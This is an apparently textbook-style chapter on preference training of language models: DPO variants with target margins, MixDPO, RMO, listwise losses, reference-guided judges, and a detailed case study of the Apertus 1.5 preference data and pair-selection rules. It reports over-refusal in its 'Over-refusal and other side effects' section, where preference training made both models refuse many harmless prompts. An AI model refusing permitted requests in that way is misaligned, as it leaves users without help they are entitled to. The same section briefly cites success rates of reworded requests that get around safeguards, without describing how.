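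SFT can beat DPO when it trains on better responses to the same prompts. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the much larger DeepSeek-V3 answer the UltraFeedback prompts. SFT on its answers raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 25.0% to 53.9%. DPO on the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model, gave 49.2%. SFT on the top response is therefore a good first step when that response is much better than what the model already writes.

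### DPO with a target margin

DPO treats all pairs alike, however far apart their grades are. A target margin γ changes this by requiring a certain separation between the two responses:

loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − γ)

In DPO, r(y) is β times the log of the response's probability relative to the starting model, so r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) is the implicit margin. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With γ = 1, a pair with an implicit margin of 1 has a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.27, so training pushes the responses apart for longer. The weight falls gradually as the margin grows, both below and above the target, so the target is not a hard limit.

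The simplest choice is the same γ for every pair. SimPO, from 2024, does this with a different reward, the average log-probability per token:

r(y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens. If the average is −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one, and β = 2, the difference in reward is 0.4. With γ = 1, the pair's weight is 0.65, compared with 0.40 without a target. But a fixed γ demands as much separation between A and B, which are almost equally good, as between A and E.

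Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, instead set γ from the difference in scores. Their method, ODPO, uses

γ = α · f(score of y⁺ − score of y⁻)

where f is an increasing function and α controls the strength. With α = 1 and f leaving the difference unchanged, γ is 0.05 for A over B, 0.65 for A over D and 2.15 for A over E. At the start of training, the three pairs then have weights of 0.51, 0.66 and 0.90, while ordinary DPO gives each of them 0.50.

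The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the chosen response has the higher reward when both rewards contain a certain kind of random noise. Subtracting γ from the difference in rewards gives the probability that the chosen response's reward is higher by more than γ.

Amini and colleagues tested ODPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They varied the settings of both methods and looked for the best trade-offs between a high reward and a small change from the starting model. ODPO produced 100%, 66% and 100% of these trade-offs with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, respectively. The rewards came from a classifier that also defined success, so they contained no judge error. With a real judge, ODPO gives the most weight to the widest margins, including those that are wide because of the judge's bias. Judge scores and implicit margins also have different units, so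 α needs tuning for each judge.

A third option is to adjust γ for each pair during training. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recalculates γ for every batch from the model's own margins. Its method, γ-PO, lowers γ most for pairs that the model separates poorly, and a penalty keeps the values from differing too much. Suppose two pairs have margins of 2 and 0 and both start with γ = 1, which gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73. Changing γ to 1.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second moves the weights to 0.33 and 0.67, so the more ambiguous pair still counts more, but by less than before.

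Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the average of three chat win rates by 2.1 to 5.8 points for all four models tested, and training took only about 0.5% longer. There is weaker evidence that γ-PO protects against wrong labels. When Sun and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels for a Mistral model, γ-PO still averaged 24.7% to SimPO's 23.1%, but its average had fallen by 4.3 points and SimPO's by 3.8. The lead therefore seems to come from better training in general, not from resistance to noise.

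ODPO and γ-PO can set very different targets for the same pair, since the judge's margin often differs from the implicit margin. ODPO makes more sense if the judge's margins are reliable. γ-PO only needs to know which response in the pair ranks higher.

### ξ-DPO: setting the target from the data

A target reward margin γ that works on one dataset can ruin training on another. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SimPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs with small reward gaps and on pairs with large ones. On the small-gap data, the win rate was 49.5% with γ = 1, 46.9% with γ = 3 and 3.2% with γ = 6. On the large-gap data, the win rate stayed between 30% and 31.5%.

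Part of this contrast comes from β, which was 2 for the small gaps and 10 for the large ones. SimPO reaches its target when the average log-probabilities differ by γ / β. With γ = 6, the required difference is 3.0 for the small gaps and 0.6 for the large ones, so the target was much harder to reach with the small-gap data.

ξ-DPO avoids the problem by measuring the gap as a ratio. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the ratio is

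m = (a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

The value of m always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out. Averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give m = 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2. Before training, the developer computes m for every pair and sets the target ξ at a high percentile of those values. The loss is the squared distance between m and ξ, with almost no penalty for pairs that already exceed the target. Without this exception, training pulled well-separated responses back together, and the win rate of a Llama-3-8B model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

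Fan and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile when a strong reward model ranked the responses, because such a model can pick out small differences, and the 99.9th percentile when a weaker model ranked them. On Llama data ranked by a stronger reward model, the 95th percentile gave 57.5%, while the 99.9th gave 19.2% and led to repetitive text. On Mistral data ranked by a weaker reward model, the 99.9th percentile did better, with 33.2% compared to 29.3% for the 95th. With these settings, ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on four datasets.

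A developer can measure the gaps to see what a percentile means for a particular dataset, but still has to test more than one percentile, because the spread of gaps can't determine the choice by itself. Two of the Llama datasets had nearly the same spread, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35, but the team used a target of 0.90 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The team compared both percentiles on only one dataset of each kind.

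### MixDPO: using SFT for close pairs

Pairs with small judge margins are the most likely to have the wrong label, so many developers drop them. MixDPO, the method of Pang and colleagues, uses them for SFT instead:

1. Sort the pairs by judge margin, from largest to smallest.
2. Train with DPO on the pairs with a margin of at least 0.5.
3. Train with SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs.

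On UltraFeedback, this sent 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs to SFT. The method needs no extra grading because it uses the dataset's existing scores.

To see how close pairs affect DPO, the team divided UltraFeedback into three groups by margin and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The results got worse as the margins got smaller. With close pairs, the loss also fell more slowly, and the model learned to rank fewer of its training pairs correctly.

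Pang and colleagues suspect a problem called likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. When the two are nearly the same, making the rejected one less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. This doesn't apply to SFT, which doesn't use rejected responses.

Label errors are another possible explanation. If the judge ranks A and B in the wrong order, DPO trains the model to avoid the better response, while SFT trains it on the second-best one. Using SFT on these pairs works only if both responses are good. Two poor responses can also have a small margin, so a minimum score for the SFT examples would make sense.

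A second experiment tested whether close pairs are still useful. Three versions of the model went through the same DPO training on the wide-margin pairs. One stopped there, and the other two continued training on the close pairs, one with DPO and the other with SFT. The SFT version clearly had the highest length-corrected win rate, so the close pairs contained useful information that DPO had not extracted.

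The next table shows the main results. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates (%), and the Arena-Hard scores are win rates that count a tie as half a win. SelectiveDPO also sorts the pairs but drops the hardest ones.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model after SFT) | 3.7 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
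| DPO | 9.4 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 15.0 |
| SimPO | 6.8 | 32.5 | 4.3 | 19.5 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 26.3 | 7.7 | 20.5 |

MixDPO was best in three of the four columns but fell 5 points behind DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 also depended heavily on which pairs went to SFT, as these results for Llama-3-8B show:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|
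| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 |
| MixDPO, SFT below a margin of 0.5 | 14.4 |
| MixDPO, SFT below a margin of 1.0 | 6.5 |
| MixDPO, SFT below a margin of 1.5 | 3.8 |
| MixDPO, closest tenth of pairs swapped with the next tenth | 8.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term added for every pair | 4.3 |

Raising the threshold to 1.0 made MixDPO worse than ordinary DPO, and at 1.5 the improvement almost disappeared. Using the reward model's margins instead of the original scores gave a win rate of 7.1%, also below DPO. On the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both kinds of margin beat DPO, with win rates of 29.0% and 29.5% compared with 19.5%. MixDPO is worth trying on the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins, but the threshold needs testing on more than one benchmark.

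### RMO: mixing different gaps in each batch

Models train on batches, small groups of examples that together determine one update. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) chooses which pairs go into the same batch so that their margins differ as much as possible. Each margin here is the model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, not the judge margin.

The method sorts the pairs by gap and assigns them to the batches in turn. It then tries random swaps between batches and keeps those that increase the total variance within batches. For example, suppose four pairs with gaps of −20, −10, 10 and 20 are split into two batches of two. Grouping neighbours gives a total variance of 50. Assigning the pairs in turn puts −20 with 10 and −10 with 20, for a total of 450. A swap then puts −20 with 20 and −10 with 10, which raises the total to 500.

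RMO also filters the pairs and adds a term to the loss. The filter removes pairs where the starting model favours the rejected response and a model trained on all the data favours it even more. It also removes some of the pairs with small gaps. The added term penalises pairs whose gap is below the median.

Ru and colleagues trained four small models on about 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, corrected for length, in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

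| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, similar gaps in each batch | 49.7 | 49.7 | 56.7 | 54.7 |
| DPO, random batches | 54.0 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| DPO, varied gaps in each batch | 56.4 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 59.7 |
| Filter and loss term, random batches | 57.8 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| Full RMO | 59.8 | 55.7 | 62.4 | 61.3 |

Varied batches beat random ones for every model, by 2.1 to 3.9 points. The effect is surprisingly large, because random batches are already varied and the method raised their variance by only 7% to 8%. The uncorrected win rates have a standard error of about 1.75 points, so the gain for any one model could be due to chance.

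The gaps may also reflect length more than quality. Each gap is the difference between two responses' log-probabilities, summed over all tokens. At an average of −1 per token, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a gap of about −100. Varying the gaps would then mostly mix pairs where the chosen response is longer with pairs where the rejected one is. That could still be useful, since it stops a whole batch from pushing the model towards longer or shorter answers.

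MixDPO's sorting puts pairs with similar judge margins in the same batch, while RMO varies the model's own margins within a batch. Because these are different margins, a developer could combine the methods by keeping MixDPO's overall order and varying the model's own margins among pairs with similar judge margins, though neither paper tested this.

### Training on ranked lists

For three responses in the order A, B, C, the Plackett–Luce probability is

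p(A, B, C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

The two fractions stand for the two picks, A from all three responses and then B from the remaining two. With r(y) as in DPO, the loss is −log p. At the start, all three rewards are 0, the probability is 1/6 and the loss is 1.79. If training raises r(A) to 1.0 and r(B) to 0.5 while r(C) stays at 0, then

p(A, B, C) = 2.72 / 5.37 × 1.65 / 2.65 = 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.32

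and the loss falls to 1.15. The reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of only 0.07.

The loss pushes B down because it ranks below A and up because it ranks above C. With these rewards, the net push is 0.49 upwards for A, 0.07 upwards for B and 0.56 downwards for C. Splitting the list into three DPO pairs would give B no net push.

If the judge can identify the best response but can't rank the others, the second fraction can be left out, which makes the probability in the example 0.51. *STAIF* (2026) uses this shorter form, which compares one good response with several unordered worse ones.

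Other methods change how much each position in the list counts. According to *Follow the Winners* (2026), LiPO weights each pair by how much it contributes to a measure of ranking quality. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* gives more weight to the top positions and to responses that are further apart in the ranking. With three responses, it pushes the first up with a net weight of 0.67, the second up with 0.11 and the third down with 0.78. Two versions of this method consistently beat Plackett–Luce training on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The training data included only lists whose neighbouring responses had clearly different scores, so the result may not hold for near-ties.

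For less certain rankings, *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* adds a correction based on the worst possible order, which is the reverse of the model's current order. This prepares the model for possible errors in the ranking but can't locate them. Merging near-ties before training is a more direct remedy.

### Using strong answers as references for the judge

After SFT on the DeepSeek-V3 answers, Shi and colleagues used the same answers a second time, to help a judge compare the trained model's own responses:

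1. DeepSeek-V3 answers about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, at a total cost of about $40.
2. The model trains with SFT on these answers.
3. The trained model writes five new responses to each prompt at temperature 0.8.
4. The same model acts as the judge. It compares all ten pairs of responses, with the DeepSeek-V3 answer as a reference.
5. The responses with the best and worst average results form a pair for DPO.

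The team first tested whether a reference helps a judge, using 11 open models, five human-labelled datasets and references from GPT-4o. Average accuracy rose from 73.7% without a reference to 79.1% with a prompt that told the judge to check facts against the reference and mark down content that goes beyond it. An earlier prompt that included the reference but gave little guidance on using it reached only 74.0%. Weak judges gained most. Llama-3-8B improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while one 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse.

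The next table gives the training results (%), with length-corrected win rates for AlpacaEval. Training for the last four rows started from the model after SFT on the DeepSeek-V3 answers.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-V3 answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
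| DPO, scored by word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| DPO, model as judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| DPO, model as judge with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| DPO, separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the gain after SFT came from DPO on the model's own responses, which worked well even without a reference. The reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points and let the small judge match or slightly outperform a separately trained reward model. It helped most on coding and mathematics. For Qwen, it helped less on creative tasks, where a good answer can differ greatly from the reference.

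References from a weaker model can also help. Using GPT-4o-mini's answers as references raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 41.7% to 58.3%, almost as high as with DeepSeek-V3's answers. On AlpacaEval, however, they added only 1.8 points, for a final score of 44.4%, compared with 73.1% using DeepSeek-V3's.

A developer who already has a pool of graded responses can train a model to imitate the top response for each prompt, then use that response as the standard for judging new ones. Any error in the top response affects both steps, so it is better to leave prompts whose best response has a low score out of both.

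## A complete case: the Apertus 1.5 preference data

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre. CSCS (2026) announced the release in July. In October, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) described in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* how they built the preference data and how it affected both models. They also published the graded responses and the finished preference pairs, so anyone can check the steps.

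Before preference training, both models went through SFT and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

### Prompts, candidate pool and judge

The team took 259,922 prompts from Olmo 3's preference data and discarded their responses and labels. After removing prompts that overlapped with its benchmarks and applying a length limit of 3,600 tokens, it had 245,898 prompts left, each of which produced one pair. Code makes up 17% of this set, instructions with precise constraints 15%, science 14%, chat 12%, and mathematics and safety 11% each. Some prompts appear more than once, and each copy got its own responses and pair, so these prompts have more weight in training.

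The candidate pool had 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Mistral and EuroLLM families. The team ran each model once on every prompt, at temperature 1.0 and without having it write out its reasoning first. This produced 6.2 million responses, with none missing except one model's answers to 1,969 prompts. About 5% of these responses went unused because the team later dropped 14,024 prompts.

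The team used Qwen3-235B as the judge, prompting it without fine-tuning it for judging. It graded each response from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four dimensions. The overall score is the mean of the four expected ratings, which were strongly correlated (0.84 to 0.92). The team built the pairs by max-min selection because it had done best in Melikidze and colleagues' comparison and fits the delta learning hypothesis.

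### Scores at both ends of the scale

With such an uneven pool, nearly every pair combines an excellent response with a very bad one:

| | Mean | Lowest 5% are below | Median | Highest 5% are above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 4.90 | 4.35 | 4.998 | 5.00 |
| Rejected response | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.003 | 1.74 |
| Judge margin | 3.77 | 2.80 | 3.97 | 4.00 |

Half the pairs have a margin within 0.03 of the maximum, which is 4, and 96.7% of the rejected responses score below 2. Random grading errors are therefore very unlikely to have reversed many pairs. But the margins are far wider than other studies found useful. The average margin is nearly seven times the gap of 0.55 at which the benefit stopped growing in Geng and colleagues' experiments, and the upper limit in CAPS would exclude at least 93% of the Apertus pairs.

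The team set no minimum for the chosen response's score or for the margin. On 527 prompts, even the best of the 24 responses scored below 2, so the model learned to prefer one bad answer to another. On 191 prompts, even the worst response scored at least 4.9, so the ranking is little better than a guess. These cases are rare, and requiring a score of at least 4 for the chosen response would have removed only 3.2% of the pairs.

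A less visible problem is that the top scores are very close together. A score of 4.998 means that the judge gave the rating 5 a probability of about 99.8%, averaged over the four dimensions. If two strong responses score 4.998 and 4.995, the first is chosen because of a 0.3 percentage point difference in that probability. Either would be a good chosen response, but differences this small can decide which model's style appears most often among the chosen responses.

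### Which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses

A few models supplied most of the responses on each side. The table shows the five models with the most chosen responses and the four with the most rejected ones.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Mean score | Share of chosen (%) | Share of rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (also the judge) | 235 | 4.65 | 21.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | 4.69 | 16.2 | 0.1 |
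| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 | 4.60 | 11.6 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 675 | 4.52 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 | 4.51 | 8.9 | <0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 2.19 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 16.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 1.82 | 0.1 | 18.9 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1.7 | 1.60 | 0.1 | 37.5 |

EuroLLM-1.7B wrote more than a third of the rejected responses, and the last four models together wrote 80%. The judge supplied more chosen responses than any other model, although Qwen3.5-397B had a slightly higher mean score. Xu and colleagues note that they can't rule out that the judge favoured its own answers.

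Size doesn't explain the low scores. Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, scored 1.82, while a Qwen3 model of the same size scored 4.38 and one with only 0.6 billion scored 2.62. Part of the difference may come from the sampling settings. The team used the same temperature for every model but left settings such as top-p at each model's defaults, and the Qwen3 defaults exclude the least likely tokens. At temperature 1.0, a model that doesn't exclude these tokens is more likely to pick one and become incoherent.

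### What the pairs could teach besides quality

The formula that Curci and colleagues used for bullet points also works for the identity of the writer. For every model with a larger share of chosen than of rejected responses, take the difference between the two shares. These differences add up to 0.89, so someone who knows only which model wrote a response can guess whether it was chosen or rejected with an accuracy of

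accuracy = 1/2 + 0.89 / 2 = 94%

If one model had written every chosen response and another every rejected one, knowing the writer would be enough to tell chosen from rejected 100% of the time. Max-min selection kept picking the same few models, so using 24 added much less variety than the size of the pool suggests. Qwen models wrote 76% of the chosen responses and 14% of the rejected ones, so knowing only whether a Qwen model wrote a response is enough to tell which kind it is 81% of the time.

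The effect on training can only be inferred, because nobody has trained a model on these pairs with the writers' identities balanced. A model could lower its loss by copying the length, layout and typical phrases of a large Qwen model, whether or not those make an answer better. It could also learn to avoid common faults of very small models, such as garbled text, repetition or answers in the wrong language. A 70-billion-parameter model rarely makes the mistakes of a 1.7-billion-parameter one, so this would help it little. Curci and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters but expect the same mechanism in larger ones. Larger models matter here because, of the two released models, only the 70-billion-parameter one was trained on these pairs.

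### Stored pairs and on-policy pairs

Xu and colleagues use the term "offline DPO" for training on the stored pairs. They used a version that divides each response's log-probability by its length, with β = 25. When both responses are 250 tokens long, this corresponds to β = 0.1 in ordinary DPO. In trials on an older 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, the length-normalized version raised the average score from 47.8 to 53.4, while the best of 60 settings for ordinary DPO reached 51.9.

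The alternative, online DPO, creates new pairs during training:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt in the batch (12 for the smaller Apertus model and 8 for the larger).
2. A judge grades them, and the best and worst form a pair.
3. The model trains on these pairs and then answers the next batch.

The responses therefore stay on-policy throughout training, which requires a fast judge. The team switched to Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller and newer model that runs on one computing node instead of four. As before, they did not fine-tune the judge, and they had it grade only helpfulness. On JudgeBench, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the large judge grading the same dimension. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the figures were 80.9% and 67.9%. A third candidate of similar size scored 10 points lower than the large judge on RewardBench 2, so not every newer model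 would have been a safe replacement.

Online DPO for the smaller model took about 2.9 million judge requests, compared with 25 million for the stored pool. The whole run took less than 12 hours on 24 nodes, eight of which ran the judge. But unlike the stored pairs, which can train any number of models, the online pairs suit only the model that generated them.

The next table compares the training routes that start from one intermediate 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, a version of the model saved after SFT. The development benchmarks guided the team's decisions. The team never used the six held-out benchmarks to choose between checkpoints.

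| Training | Development average | Held-out average | IFEval (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 20.4 |
| Stored pairs | 54.0 | 50.8 | 80.8 | 49.9 |
| On-policy pairs | 54.6 | 52.0 | 83.9 | 38.6 |
| Stored pairs, then on-policy pairs | 55.4 | 53.5 | 85.0 | 49.4 |
| Both kinds in every batch | 55.5 | 53.8 | 85.0 | 41.1 |

The stored pairs more than doubled the chat score, while the on-policy pairs improved instruction following more. Combining the two gave the best averages, though by less than a point on the development benchmarks.

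In an earlier test, a programming error meant that the starting model wrote all the responses, instead of the current model as it was updated during training. Training still raised the average from 51.7 to 56.1, compared with 55.4 for stored pairs from the pool. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using the model's own responses, even when an earlier version wrote them. The team did not repeat the test with the error fixed, so the value of constantly updating the model that writes the responses remains unclear.

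### Why the two models followed different routes

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team repeated the comparison on four final SFT checkpoints. This time, on-policy pairs alone worked as well as the mixture of both kinds, so the team used only on-policy pairs to train the released model.

Another test supports that choice. Training a final SFT checkpoint on stored pairs barely changed its IFEval score, from 80.2% to 80.0%, while training it on on-policy pairs raised the score to 86.1%. Reinforcement learning with programs that check every constraint reached 85.8%. Grading for helpfulness alone therefore worked as well on this benchmark as checking the constraints directly.

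The same recipe did not suit the 70-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning had already shortened its average chat response from 367 to 253 tokens, and on-policy pairs made the responses even shorter. The table shows how each kind of training changed the model after reinforcement learning.

| Training | Average score | Chat score | Response length (tokens) | Repetitive outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
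| None | 54.0 | 19.5 | 253 | 10.6 |
| Stored pairs | 56.1 | 39.5 | 501 | 10.6 |
| On-policy pairs | 55.5 | 24.2 | 231 | 2.2 |
| Both kinds in every batch | 55.6 | 24.4 | 242 | 1.1 |

This is probably because the responses used in on-policy training are limited to what the model already writes. If all eight are short, the best one is short too. The stored pairs contain longer responses from other models, and training on them doubled the length of the model's responses.

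The stored pairs also lowered the average for knowledge from 59.4 to 56.4 and for instruction following from 88.5 to 84.1. They did not reduce repetitive outputs, although many of the rejected responses were probably incoherent. This fits the suspicion that a small model's failures are of little use for correcting a large model's. On-policy pairs, whose rejected responses can contain the model's actual failures, removed most of the repetition.

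The team therefore trained the 70-billion-parameter model on the stored pairs first and on-policy pairs second. The finished model's responses average 495 tokens, and 3.3% of its outputs are repetitive.

The larger model also needed a lower learning rate and a larger β for the on-policy stage. In a test on the older 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, using the smaller model's settings shortened responses from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered the coding average from 60.5 to 44.3. With a lower learning rate and a larger β, the coding average stayed at about 60.

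### Final gains

The next table shows scores before and after the whole preference stage. GPT-4.1 judged the two chat benchmarks here, so the AlpacaEval 2 scores are not comparable with those in the earlier trials.

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 development benchmarks | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of six held-out benchmarks | 50.2 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
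| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 20.6 | 32.7 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 19.7 | 33.6 | 27.4 | 66.2 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 27.6 | 75.5 | 73.9 | 77.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 66.7 |

The gains are much smaller on the held-out benchmarks (2.4 and 0.7 points) than on the development benchmarks (5.5 and 5.9 points). The held-out benchmarks cover only knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and multilingual questions, and leave out chat and tool use, where preference training helped most. But the difference may also mean that the team's choices fit the development benchmarks too closely.

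A few benchmarks also account for much of the average gain. For the larger model, the two chat benchmarks contribute about a third of it. For the smaller model, CommonsenseQA contributes 1.3 of the 5.5 points, but this looks more like a recovery than a new ability. Reinforcement learning had lowered the CommonsenseQA score from 50.8 to 27.6, and the intermediate checkpoint from the earlier comparison had scored 74.5 before any preference training.

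The released 8-billion-parameter model went through one more short stage, which trained it to follow the project's published principles. Its development average rose to 55.0, and its held-out average fell to 51.7.

### Over-refusal and other side effects

Both models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests during the preference stage. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 79.0% for the smaller model and from 24.7% to 67.6% for the larger one. Xu and colleagues caution that refusing some of these prompts is legitimate, so the figures show a trend rather than the true rate of mistaken refusals, but the smaller model's 71-point rise is too large to dismiss.

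The stored pairs can't have caused the rise in the smaller model, because it never trained on them. Both models' preference training used the same prompts, on-policy judge and max-min selection. One possible cause is the roughly 26,000 safety prompts. If the judge gives refusals the highest grades on these, max-min selection will repeatedly choose a refusal over the most compliant answer, and the model may learn to refuse harmless prompts with similar wording too. The team has not tested this explanation. A first check would be to count how often the chosen response is a refusal on each type of prompt.

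More refusals did not make the smaller model secure. After its last training stage, it complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test, but with 31.5% of harmful requests that people had reworded to get around its safeguards.

Preference training used only text, but it improved most of the models' image skills, including reading documents and solving visual mathematics problems. However, scores for marking the position of a described object fell by about 17 points. The models still found the right object but drew the box around it too loosely. The refusal rate and this object-marking test are not among the 37 development benchmarks, so neither decline lowered the average the team used to measure progress.

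## What filtering gains and costs compared with unfiltered model outputs

The Apertus team graded 6.2 million responses to build fewer than 250,000 pairs. Whether that much grading is worthwhile depends on what the developer would have used instead. There are three simpler kinds of data, and people often confuse them:

- Unfiltered outputs for SFT: one strong model answers every prompt, and the developer trains on all its answers. There is no judge and no rejected response.
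- Random pairs: a judge grades two randomly drawn responses, and the better one becomes the chosen response. The judge decides the label but not which responses form the pair.
- Size-based pairs: a large model's response is always the chosen one and a small model's the rejected one. There is no judge.

Random pairs and selected pairs both have a judge's labels, so a gain over random pairs measures the value of choosing which responses to pair. A gain over size-based pairs measures the combined effect of the judge and the wider pool. Neither comparison shows whether training on selected pairs works better than SFT on one good teacher's answers.

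### Nine selection rules on the same prompts

The widest comparison is ActiveUltraFeedback, which Melikidze and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. They tested nine rules for selecting one pair of responses per UltraFeedback prompt from the 30-model pool. They used each rule's pairs to train a reward model and to fine-tune Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO.

Four of the rules are random pairing, UltraFeedback's rule (the best of four responses against a random one of the other three), max-min selection over all 30 responses, and pairing by model size (Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B). Three more, InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB, come from research on finding the best option through comparisons. The team developed DRTS and DeltaUCB itself.

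The gains in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting model averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat).

| Rule | Responses graded per prompt | Mean gain, four benchmarks | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 | Mean gain on the other three | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
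| Random pairs | 2 | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.025 | 0.287 |
| Max-min selection | 30 | 0.111 | 0.289 | 0.052 | 0.318 |
| Size-based pairs | 0 | 0.137 | 0.316 | 0.077 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.259 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
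| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.281 | 0.067 | 0.339 |

Grading more responses did not help by itself. UltraFeedback's pairing rule requires twice as many grades as random pairing but did slightly worse with DPO. The four rules that did well all pair a good response with a much worse one, which is consistent with the delta learning hypothesis.

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for between 51% and 65% of the total gain for these four rules. Without it, DRTS moves ahead of the size-based pairs, and max-min selection's lead over random pairs shrinks from 0.065 to 0.016. The rest of that lead comes from TruthfulQA. Max-min selection raised the GSM8K score by 0.022, compared with 0.024 for random pairs. It lowered the IFEval score by 0.016, while random pairs raised it by 0.028. A developer who cares mainly about mathematics or precise instructions would therefore have done no better by grading all 30 responses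 than by using random pairs.

The size-based pairs did worst for training reward models. A reward model has to score responses from many sources, and pairs from the same two Qwen models give it little variety to learn from.

### How the two active methods choose a pair

DRTS and DeltaUCB try to find pairs with a wide gap without having the judge grade every response. They work through the prompts in batches of 64:

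1. All 30 models answer each prompt.
2. A 4-billion-parameter reward model, which stays frozen, turns each response into a vector. Twenty small networks each predict a reward from this vector. Their average is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.
3. The method uses the estimates and their uncertainty to select two responses.
4. The judge grades these two on four dimensions, and the one with the higher mean becomes the chosen response.
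5. The small networks train on the pairs collected so far, which improves the predictions for the next batch.

The two methods differ only in step 3. Both start from a range for each response, which runs from the estimate minus one or two standard deviations to the estimate plus the same amount. Suppose that three responses have these ranges:

| Response | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
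| Q | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| R | −1.0 | −1.3 to −0.7 |

DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random number from each response's range and picks the response with the highest number, which is P 81% of the time and Q 19% of the time. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest number, which is always R here. Most pairs are therefore P and R, but it sometimes pairs Q with R because Q's quality is uncertain.

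DeltaUCB uses no random draws. It picks the pair with the highest best-case probability of a win:

best-case p(a beats b) = σ(top of a's range − bottom of b's range)

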